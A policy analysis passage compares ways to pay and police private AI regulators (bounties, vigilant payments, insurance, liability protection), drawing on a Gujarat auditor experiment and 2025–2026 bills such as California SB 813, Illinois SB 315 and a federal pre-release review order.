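Good testing costs a regulator 1 more per company than weak testing, so without government money every regulator would choose to be weak. Bova and colleagues compare two ways to pay for it. A bounty rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A vigilant payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses unsafe behavior. With either payment set at 1.2, regulators earn these amounts per company:

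| Companies' behavior | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, weak regulator | Vigilant, good regulator | Vigilant, weak regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A bounty of 1.2 doesn't cover the cost of good testing even when every company is unsafe, because the regulator collects it only 60% of the time. With a bounty of 2, a good regulator would earn 0.2 per company, but only until the companies noticed the better tests and became safe. It would then collect no bounties and lose 1 per company, whatever the size of the bounty. It would therefore stop investing in good testing, and the companies could go back to skipping precautions.

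This result depends partly on companies knowing how good their regulator is. If they didn't know, some might risk being unsafe in the hope that their regulator was weak, and regulators could earn bounties by catching them. Even then, a bounty of 5 would cover the cost of good testing only if at least a third of companies were unsafe. Bounties also give regulators a reason to exaggerate or invent violations.

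Vigilant payments work best with companies that respond to the quality of their regulator. A good regulator keeps them safe and earns 0.2, while a weak one lets them become unsafe and loses its payment. In general, the payment *g* has to satisfy

*g* > 1/(1 − *p_l*²),

where *p_l* is the probability that a weak regulator catches an unsafe company. If weak regulators catch nobody, *g* must exceed 1, the extra cost of good testing. If they catch half of unsafe companies, it must exceed 1.33.

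These payments don't make every company safe. If all companies become safe whatever their regulator does, a weak regulator keeps 1.2, while a good one keeps only 0.2 after paying for its tests. Regulators then become complacent, and unsafe companies can return. Still, regulators invest in good tests much more often under these payments than under bounties. In *Both eyes open*, the journal version, Bova et al. (2024) found that adding bounties to vigilant payments only weakened the benefits.

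The journal version also distinguishes these bounties from the "bug bounties" that software companies pay to outsiders who find flaws. A company that offers a bug bounty wants to hear about its flaws and usually faces no punishment for them. If a regulator penalized companies for the flaws found this way, bug bounties could develop the same problems as bounties for regulators.

### When private regulators give up

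At a setback risk of 0.1, even good tests don't deter the companies in this example, because they gain too much from speed. A good regulator would lose 0.57 on each company, so private regulators stop investing, and each company earns about 68 per round. A government agency that kept testing and punishing would reduce those earnings to 43 without making anyone safer. Bova and colleagues therefore find that private regulators cause much less over-regulation than an agency equally able to detect violations, although the agency is better at preventing unsafe behavior when the risk is high.

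The comparison favors private regulators partly because of the cases it covers. Bova and colleagues treat every speed advantage from 1 to 5 and every setback risk from 0 to 1 as equally likely in their welfare calculations. In about 60% of those combinations, companies as a group do better by taking risks, so a regulator that often gives up looks good on average.

Private regulators give up on good testing when carelessness is very profitable for companies, even though it may still be harmful. If most of the harm falls on outsiders, companies may ignore the tests in the cases where the public most needs them. The government could raise its payment to regulators until good testing is profitable even when companies stay unsafe, which takes a payment of about 2.8 in the example. But regulators would then also keep punishing companies in cases where the risk really is low. Bova and colleagues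 accept this drawback when external harm is large.

The model also leaves out the part of the proposal that critics attack most, which is that developers choose and pay their regulator. In the model, companies don't choose their regulator, and only the government rewards good testing. In a regulatory market, the government's payment for vigilance would have to outweigh the business a regulator loses by being strict.

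### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting factories to hire a certified private auditor every year. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly select about half of 473 factories and change the rules for them.

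Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent engineers who measured the same factories found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Competition had lowered the price of audits, but mostly because auditors did less work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 for a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

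The researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers rechecked 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on their accuracy.

By the end of the second year, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limits had fallen from 29% to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

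Pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones, though the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. Honest audits put the dirtiest factories at the most risk, because the state reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Like a vigilant payment, it rewarded auditors for being right, whether or not they found a violation.

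The Gujarat results are good evidence that private inspectors can be honest, and a reason to be wary of letting companies choose them. An AI regulator could copy the Gujarat rules by collecting fees from developers, assigning private regulators at random and rechecking some of their work. Private regulators could still compete for licenses and bonuses, but they would have less reason to cut costs for developers. The government would also have to set the fee, which in Gujarat was almost twice the market price.

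### Finding out who failed

Gujarat's regulator had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it. Some AI outcomes are almost as easy to specify, such as the accident rate of self-driving cars. But whether a test justifies "high confidence" that a model won't help terrorists is a matter of judgment, and competent experts may disagree.

A government can set a numerical target for safety. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Such a target is easy to enforce, but it measures answers to test questions instead of harm. A private regulator could meet it by helping developers pass the test, even if that doesn't reduce harm.

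Vigilant payments also require the government to find out when a private regulator has missed something. The model assumes that it always does. Suppose instead that it discovers only a share *q* of missed failures. A weak regulator then keeps its payment with probability 1 − *q*, and good testing pays only if

*g* > 1/*q*.

The payment has to exceed 1 if the government discovers every failure, and 10 if it discovers one in ten. In Gujarat, engineers usually rechecked a reading within about two weeks, but a flaw that could help someone build a weapon might go undiscovered for years, or until it causes a disaster.

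Hadfield and Clark suggest that the government could test a private regulator's procedures by attacking systems the regulator has approved. The government could also plant a known flaw in a copy of a model and see whether the regulator finds it. Either approach would reveal careless testing before a disaster occurs, but only for dangers the government already knows how to look for.

### Taking away a license

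The threat of losing its license can keep a private regulator honest without a very large payment, because losing the license would mean losing years of income. But the threat has to be credible. In Gujarat, auditors filed false reports even though they already risked losing their certification for it.

Hadfield and Clark argue that a government could supervise private regulators more easily than developers, because it might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Regulators would also have a reason to expose competitors that cheat. This argument is convincing for an industry like banking or hiring software, but much less so for frontier AI. Six companies signed September's White House accord. If three private regulators divided them evenly, each would have two clients and would lose half its business if either left. Closing one regulator would leave two developers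 without oversight until they found another.

Hadfield and Clark accept that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. Similarly, in the journal version of the race model, reducing the number of AI companies to 10 weakened the benefits of vigilant payments, although reducing the number of regulators from 50 to 10 made no difference.

Weil objects that the government needs experts to judge whether a private regulator has failed, and that a government with such experts would need private regulators less. Hadfield and Clark agree that the government would have to hire technical staff and pay for robust oversight. They point to the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which followed repeated warnings that federal oversight was inadequate. But they reply that checking results still takes fewer people than inventing the tests. That seems right where results are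 easy to measure, as with car accidents, but judging a test for biological weapons may take nearly as much expertise as designing one.

### Insurers as inspectors

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to test carefully even if the developer chose the insurer. It can also charge developers with better security less or refuse to cover a reckless project. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers can pay claims, which takes much less knowledge of AI.

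The idea has a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical products. Fire insurers backed it in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, but Weil argues that the system still works because the people who buy the products are usually the ones at risk. Many victims of an AI accident would have no connection to the developer, so its customers would have less reason to demand careful tests.

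A catastrophe would bankrupt insurers before they had paid for all the damage, so they have little more reason than a paid auditor to guard against one. Weil would therefore keep public oversight of the most extreme risks and make insurers publish their assessments. Insurance could still reduce some of those risks, because better containment and theft protection prevent large accidents as well as small ones.

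### From a requirement to an advantage in court

Recent versions of the proposal rely less on forcing developers to buy oversight. In *Private Governance*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, discussed a plan to protect certified companies from liability. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman now call the private regulators independent verification organizations. They expect developers to seek verification because it would help them in court, lower their insurance premiums and win them customers. An Ohio bill, for example, would create a rebuttable presumption that a verified developer took reasonable care.

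Voluntary participation makes the plan easier to adopt and less likely to over-regulate, since a developer that finds verification too expensive can go without it. But a careless developer may also stay out, especially if it doesn't expect its victims to sue successfully.

Hadfield and Freedman would let the government revoke an organization's license if its plan proves misleading, if it loses its independence, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. They don't list missing a dangerous flaw as a reason, so an organization could follow its approved plan, miss such a flaw and keep its license. Under vigilant payments, by contrast, a regulator that misses a dangerous flaw loses its money.

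Lawmakers are trying both approaches. According to Weil, the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has approved a pilot program with up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it. California has a verification law too. Under most of these plans, Weil notes, developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

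## Legal protection for certified developers in California

California spent about a year and a half deciding whether to offer AI developers the bargain that Hadfield and Freedman describe, in which a company submits to private verification in return for protection in court. Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would originally have given near-immunity to developers whose models a private body had certified. Lawmakers removed that protection but kept the verification before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026.

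### The first offer

In March 2025, McNerney replaced the text of SB 813, originally a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records, with a plan for private bodies to certify AI models and applications (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The state's attorney general would appoint these "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to three-year terms. They would check whether developers had taken "heightened care" to prevent injuries and property damage.

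California's SB 813 would have given certified developers an affirmative defense, which lets a defendant win even if the plaintiff proves every part of the claim. The only exception would have been for intentional misconduct. The defense would also have covered companies that deployed a certified model and people who used it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for an April hearing, called this protection near total immunity.

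McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. A court would accept this as true unless the other side proved otherwise. The committee then passed the bill 10–0.

### One accident in court

The committee's staff gave an example of how much these versions differ. Suppose a developer sells a driving application to a company that runs a fleet of cars. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The victim's family then sues both companies.

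If the application has no certificate, ordinary negligence law applies. The family has to convince a jury that a company probably failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the death. The family can use the fleet company's own records of the safety problems against it, and might show that the developer's engineers skipped tests that other developers run. If there is little evidence from inside the developer, the family's lawyers may still argue that cars don't normally run people down unless someone has been careless.

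Under the March 2025 version, the developer and the fleet company would both cite the certificate in their defense, and the family would lose. The fleet company's records wouldn't help the family, because the company was careless but didn't intend to hurt anyone. The staff warned that a company in this position would be better off not looking for dangers, since knowing about a danger might make its conduct look intentional.

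The presumption would have protected only the developer, so the fleet company would be subject to ordinary law. The judge would initially assume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but the family could rebut this with evidence such as an internal report that the application failed to detect pedestrians at night.

This presumption of care is weaker than it sounds, because a family that sues for negligence has to prove carelessness anyway. It would probably matter most when the family had little evidence. Arguing that cars don't normally run people down might no longer be enough to get the case to a jury, and the developer could settle cheaply. The family could also claim that the application was a defective product. California doesn't always require proof of carelessness for such claims, so the presumption might not help the developer against them.

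### When protection rewards care

According to the findings that opened the 2025 bill, protection would encourage investment by lowering the risk of lawsuits, and developers would take more care because they had to meet the certifier's standards to qualify. A certificate also settles in advance how much care is enough, whereas a careful developer without one can still lose a lawsuit if a jury misjudges what was reasonable.

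Fathom, the bill's sponsor, similarly argues in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) that expert organizations can update their standards as the technology changes, and compares them to the private body that sets American accounting standards. Fathom had an interest in the outcome because it hoped to become a certifier itself, and it told the Senate that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify.

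The critics had two main objections. The first was that a certified developer would have little reason to look for new risks or do more than the certificate required. The second was that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards, and the worst penalty they faced was losing their designation. A coalition of advocacy groups gave the hypothetical example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down an airliner, and argued that the developer would escape liability even if its certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate.

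Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the protection was unnecessary because courts already consider industry standards. The group said a developer could use a certifier's standards in its defense without a special law if they were good, and that injured people shouldn't lose their cases because of bad ones.

Either side could be right, depending on how often careless developers get certified. Suppose precautions cost a developer $2 million. Without them, it expects to pay $5 million in damages. With them it expects to pay $1 million, since some accidents and mistaken verdicts still happen. Taking precautions therefore saves it $2 million overall. Now suppose that every careful developer gets a certificate, along with some careless ones. The savings from taking precautions, in millions of dollars, become:

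| Careless developers that get certified | Certificate halves expected damages | Certificate eliminates damages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 |
| All | 0 | −2 |

The certificate makes care more rewarding than it is without protection if certifiers pass fewer than 20% of careless developers, and less rewarding if they pass more. The threshold is 20% for both kinds of certificate because careful developers expect to pay one fifth as much in damages as careless ones ($1 million versus $5 million). Stronger protection increases the benefit when certifiers are strict and the harm when they are lenient.

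The auditors in Gujarat, whom the factories chose and paid, were far more lenient than that. They passed nearly nine in ten of the factories that exceeded the pollution limit. At that rate, a developer in the example would save $0.3 million by taking precautions if the certificate halved damages, but lose $1.4 million if it eliminated damages.

The example leaves out what happens after certification. Both versions required only that the certificate be valid when the injury occurred. Under the March version, a developer could have discovered a flaw the day after certification, left it unfixed, and kept its defense. Under the presumption, the family could have used the developer's records of the flaw against it, which is a good reason to prefer the presumption, even though it protects developers less.

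### How the protection disappeared

A Senate committee held the bill on May 23, 2025, according to Plural Policy (2025), and it made no further progress that year. In January 2026, McNerney rewrote the bill without the presumption. The certifiers became independent verification organizations, and a new state commission, rather than the attorney general, would designate them.

The Senate passed the bill over the objections of TechNet, a technology trade association that had opposed it from the start and now argued that it lacked clear incentives. The criticism was fair, since developers would pay for verification and get no specific benefit in court.

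The State Assembly made two more changes that affect developers. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes the first, a July amendment on how courts should treat audits. On August 24, lawmakers removed the commission and its task of writing two levels of safety standards, and made it explicit that no company has to hire a verifier. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37–0.

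The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains no immunity, affirmative defense, presumption or limit on damages. It keeps the July amendment, under which an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

In the pedestrian's case, the developer could tell the jury about its audit, and the family could respond with evidence that the developer was careless. If the auditor had warned the developer about the flaw, the family might use the audit too. Judges would probably have admitted this evidence without the new law, as Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025.

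Under another provision, the law doesn't make a company liable solely for failing to meet one of these standards. Victims therefore can't sue over the missed standard alone, but the provision doesn't protect a company that was negligent.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association for business software companies, thinks even this much could make audits compulsory in practice. In an August 25 letter to McNerney, it argued that companies would buy audits defensively because courts would take them into account. It also pointed out that the bill doesn't explain who identifies a standard or how a court should decide whether it applies. It asked lawmakers to add that a plaintiff can't use the absence of an audit to establish negligence, but the enacted text includes no such rule.

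The worry is reasonable, because a lawyer for the pedestrian's family could ask why the developer skipped an audit that its rivals had paid for. This pressure may be useful when it gives a large developer of dangerous models a reason to have its work checked. But the law covers all kinds of AI systems and has no exemption for small companies, so a firm with a harmless product might also pay for an audit as a precaution.

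### What California has to do by 2028

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write application requirements for verification organizations, criteria for choosing them, and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. The law doesn't set a date for designating the first organization.

Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they plan to use. The agency has to consider whether they employ enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. A verifier may charge these companies market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

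That rules out a bonus for passing a model, but a developer can still choose its verifier and hire a more lenient one next time. The law doesn't require random assignment of verifiers, payment from a central fund or surprise rechecks, which were the main changes in Gujarat. The agency might be able to add rechecks when it writes its rules.

Verifiers may also depend on developers for more than fees. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to a news article reproduced in the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The law doesn't mention free credits, so the agency will have to decide whether they compromise a verifier's independence.

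The agency must have procedures for considering grounds for suspension, including false statements, conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on a verifier's competence. Earlier versions of the bill also let the state end a designation if a certified model caused serious harm. The enacted law doesn't list this ground, although a verifier that missed an obvious danger could presumably face questions about its competence.

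To identify standards, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. Each verifier must also report every year on its methods and any changes in its funding or governance, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The January 2026 version also required these reports to include combined assessment results, but the enacted law doesn't. The public and rival developers may therefore learn how a verifier tests models but not how the models performed.

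### Auditors for California's transparency law

SB 813 defines an audit as a check of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. For frontier developers, the most relevant law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to report certain safety incidents.

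SB 53 leaves the choice of precautions largely to developers, which reduces the risk of over-regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues think this will help policymakers learn about AI risks before settling on stricter rules, but they also think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

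The checks in SB 53 are weaker than its supporters first proposed. An earlier version required an annual independent audit, with the results going to the attorney general, but lawmakers removed that requirement. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A $1 million penalty is unlikely to outweigh what a company that spends billions on computing gains by moving faster.

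SB 813 may supply competent auditors for SB 53, but it doesn't require developers to use them. Like the audits in September's White House accord, these audits would mostly test whether a developer keeps its own promises, however modest.

The companion law, AB 1405, applies to AI auditors more broadly. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote it, and Newsom signed it the same day as SB 813. It creates a state registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. The registry is due by January 1, 2029, a year after the rules for verification organizations.

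One argument for training and registering auditors before requiring audits is that the industry may not be ready to do them. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked common procedures, professional rules and the resources for complex audits. If California had required audits immediately, developers might have paid for reports that revealed little about safety. The drawback is that frontier developers will probably release several generations of models before the registry opens.

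### Two developers, two kinds of law

OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day Newsom signed them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would prefer federal rules for independent assessments but that California could help build a national system in the meantime. Lehane added that OpenAI had changed its mind about some of the bills it endorsed that day because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI is a member of the Business Software Alliance, which had opposed SB 813 two weeks earlier.

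OpenAI's endorsement is weak evidence that the law will make the company more careful, because the bill required nothing of developers and had already passed the legislature. OpenAI has also supported laws that impose requirements, including the mandatory audits in Illinois, and in August it asked California to add requirements to SB 53. Kimura, an expert, told Fortune (2026) that the added costs would slow smaller developers and could protect established companies such as OpenAI from competition.

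OpenAI has also backed Illinois's SB 3444, which would give developers much stronger protection than any version of SB 813 after the first. The bill would shield frontier developers from liability if their AI contributed to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. This would include harm from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Fortune (2026) reported in April. To qualify, a developer must have published safety and transparency reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026).

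A developer could meet these conditions without any outside check of its models. A developer that was negligent but not reckless (the last row of the table above) would qualify as easily as a careful one. The threat of a lawsuit is already a limited deterrent for catastrophes, and the bill would remove most of that deterrence.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The company seems to have taken no public position on SB 813, but it wants audits to be mandatory. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and for the government to have the power to block those that fail.

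Anthropic's proposal also addresses some problems that California left unresolved. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer and would publish their own view of its risk report. Government or pooled funding would keep them from depending on any one company's money, which would reduce the pressure to be lenient. However, compulsory tests before release could delay useful models, whereas SB 813 cannot cause such delays.

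### Other states and Congress

Ohio's House Bill 628 would offer the kind of legal protection for developers that California abandoned. Developers that chose to have a licensed private organization verify their models would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. This would give them a clearer reason to seek verification than SB 813 does, but the bill's effect would depend on how strict the verifiers were. The bill was still a proposal in July 2026, and it will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before the session ends at the end of 2026.

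The federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would protect developers in return for disclosure. It covers AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work. A developer would have to publish a description of how it tested its model and the instructions that shape the model's behavior, keep both up to date, and tell professionals about the model's limits. The developer would then be immune from civil suits over the model's errors in that work, unless it had acted recklessly or committed fraud.

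If a doctor relied on an AI tool that missed a tumor, the patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice but not the developer. Doctors would therefore have a strong reason to read the developer's documents and avoid tools with bad results. One advantage over certification is that developers can't shop for a lenient certifier, because no certifier decides who gets protection. But a developer could disclose a serious flaw without fixing it and still be immune. The bargain also wouldn't work for the pedestrian, who had no professional to judge the driving application on her behalf. Congress hasn't passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

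Illinois, by contrast, requires audits and offers developers nothing in return. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like SB 53, it requires them to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also hire an independent auditor every year and provide access to all the materials the audit reasonably requires. The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and any significant failure to follow the law. State officials can see the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

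The four measures compare as follows:

| Measure | What the developer does | Protection against injury suits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | May hire an auditor | None, but a court can consider the audit | Signed September 2026 |
| Ohio HB 628 | May hire a verifier | Presumption of reasonable care | Still a bill in July 2026 |
| Federal RISE Act | Publishes information about its model | Immunity for some errors in professional use | Introduced June 2025, not law |
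| Illinois SB 315 | Must hire an auditor every year | None | Signed July 2026 |

Illinois has a safe harbor that covers compliance with the state's requirements but not liability for injuries. A developer can meet those requirements by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. California and New York have similar provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These provisions could save developers from doing the same work twice without making it harder for victims to sue.

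The Illinois audits shouldn't slow developers much. They happen once a year and don't delay releases, and the revenue threshold exempts small companies. But as with audits under SB 53, a developer with a weak framework can pass them.

Illinois may also create much of the demand for verification that California's law does not create. SB 813 directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies commissioned to meet similar requirements elsewhere. The largest frontier developers must now pay for an annual audit in Illinois, so they could use the same one in California at little extra cost.

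## Voluntary federal review before release in the United States

State audit laws require audits of how a developer manages risk, but none of them delays a release. In 2026 the federal government began asking to examine the most capable models before release. The immediate cause was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April but kept from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to selected organizations, and later to the federal government, so that they could protect their systems first.

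On May 5, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed making this kind of head start routine. Developers would voluntarily submit models with new capabilities to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that a model put hospitals, local governments or other organizations at risk, it would alert CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which could then draw on an emergency fund to help those organizations find and fix their weaknesses. The wait would reduce harm even if the developer didn't change the model.

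Ball and Frazier wanted the tests to be voluntary partly because they doubted that the president could require them. The most likely legal basis for a requirement was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct industry in the interest of national defense. The act lets the government gather information from companies, but Ball and Frazier thought this power was poorly suited to forcing a company to hand over a model.

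Developers had two reasons to agree to voluntary federal tests before release. A company that skipped the tests would look terrible if criminals then used its model in a major attack, and voluntary tests might keep the government from imposing stricter ones. But avoiding stricter tests would benefit every developer, including those that skipped the voluntary ones, so each had a reason to leave the testing to others.

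### What the order offers

In its own draft, the White House asked for 90 days, far more than Ball and Frazier had. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony in May and canceled it about three hours beforehand. David Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, reportedly to warn that voluntary review could harden into licensing and slow American developers. Trump told reporters he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of the country's lead over China.

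Trump signed a revised version on June 2 that cut the window to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies the review to "covered frontier models." A model qualifies if its hacking ability passes a threshold on a classified benchmark. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

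This threshold depends on what a model can do, not on its training compute or its developer's size. A small company with a weak model is exempt without having to apply. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon isn't covered if it is mediocre at hacking.

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have access before the public does.

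In return, the developer gets some protection for its trade secrets and a say in who receives early access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists closer cooperation with defense and civilian agencies on security as another benefit. It also lists drawbacks, including probing questions about the model's design and training data, and the risk that hackers will target the sensitive information agencies collect.

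The order offers developers no money or protection from lawsuits, and it doesn't promise that the government will leave a model alone after the 30 days. It creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't use it to sue if the review ran late. A company that takes part may reach the market a month after a rival that doesn't, so on paper the review adds to the cost of safety without reducing the gain from skipping it.

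Under one clause, nothing in "this section" authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release. A later section preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws.

### Two delays in one summer

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers to impose export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the measures required Anthropic to suspend access for foreign users. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign.

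Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks without established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). An October analysis in Lawfare dates the models' return to July 1, which makes the interruption 19 days long.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to the public on June 26. Instead, it released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news" on social media, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. News broke on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public that week, 12 to 16 days later than planned.

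| | Days | What had to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Frazier's proposal | 14–21 | General release |
| Draft order, May | 90 | Public release |
| Signed order, June | Up to 30 | Release to trusted partners |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 | Use of models already in service |
| GPT-5.6 | 12–16 | General release |

Both delays were shorter than the order's maximum, and neither stopped the company from working on its next model. But an interruption does more harm per day than a late launch, because customers have already built the model into their work. It can also worry people outside the dispute. The British government began to assess what losing access to American models would cost its consumers and businesses, partly because of the June controls (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

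The threat of an interruption gives developers a reason to cooperate that the order itself doesn't. Suppose a developer thinks a 12-day wait will prevent a 19-day withdrawal. If a day of waiting costs as much as a day of withdrawal, the wait is worthwhile only if the withdrawal is more than 63% likely without it. If a day of withdrawal costs three times as much, that threshold falls to 21%, or to 53% if the developer waits the full 30 days. OpenAI could therefore have had good commercial reasons to accept a request it was legally free to refuse. Axios reports that OpenAI hoped to avoid Anthropic's fate.

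### A standard that developers may not be able to read

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3, the White House announced that the framework was finished but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It also withheld the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The administration doesn't seem to have released any since.

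Keeping the review criteria secret weakens the incentive to be careful because developers can't tell which safeguards would let them pass. Suppose that failing the review delays a model by a month, which costs the developer $40 million, and that a certain safeguard costs $15 million. If published criteria show that the safeguard is enough to pass, buying it leaves the developer $25 million better off. If the developer has to guess, and sees a one in four chance that this is the safeguard the reviewers want, buying it saves only $10 million in delay costs on average, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer does better not to buy it.

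When delay would cost more, secrecy can cause waste instead. If a month's delay cost $100 million, the developer might buy four such safeguards for $60 million to be sure of having the right one. It would then have spent $45 million on three safeguards that did not help it pass. A developer might also decide that lobbyists are a better investment than safeguards, since it knows who makes the decision but not on what basis.

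There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train their models to do well on published test questions, and attackers might learn from a detailed hacking benchmark. But the government could publish what a model must not be able to do, and what happens if it can, while keeping the test questions secret. Ball and Frazier's proposal relied on evaluations that the public could inspect.

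The companies may know more than the public, because the order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate." If every frontier developer has read the framework, the example above overstates the problem. If only some have, those companies can prepare while their rivals have to guess, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats developers alike.

The benchmark also determines only whether the review applies to a developer's model. The order does not set a standard for passing or explain what happens if officials dislike what they find. GPT-5.6 came out after testing and negotiations with the Commerce Department, but neither side has published terms that could guide the next developer.

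### Is this licensing?

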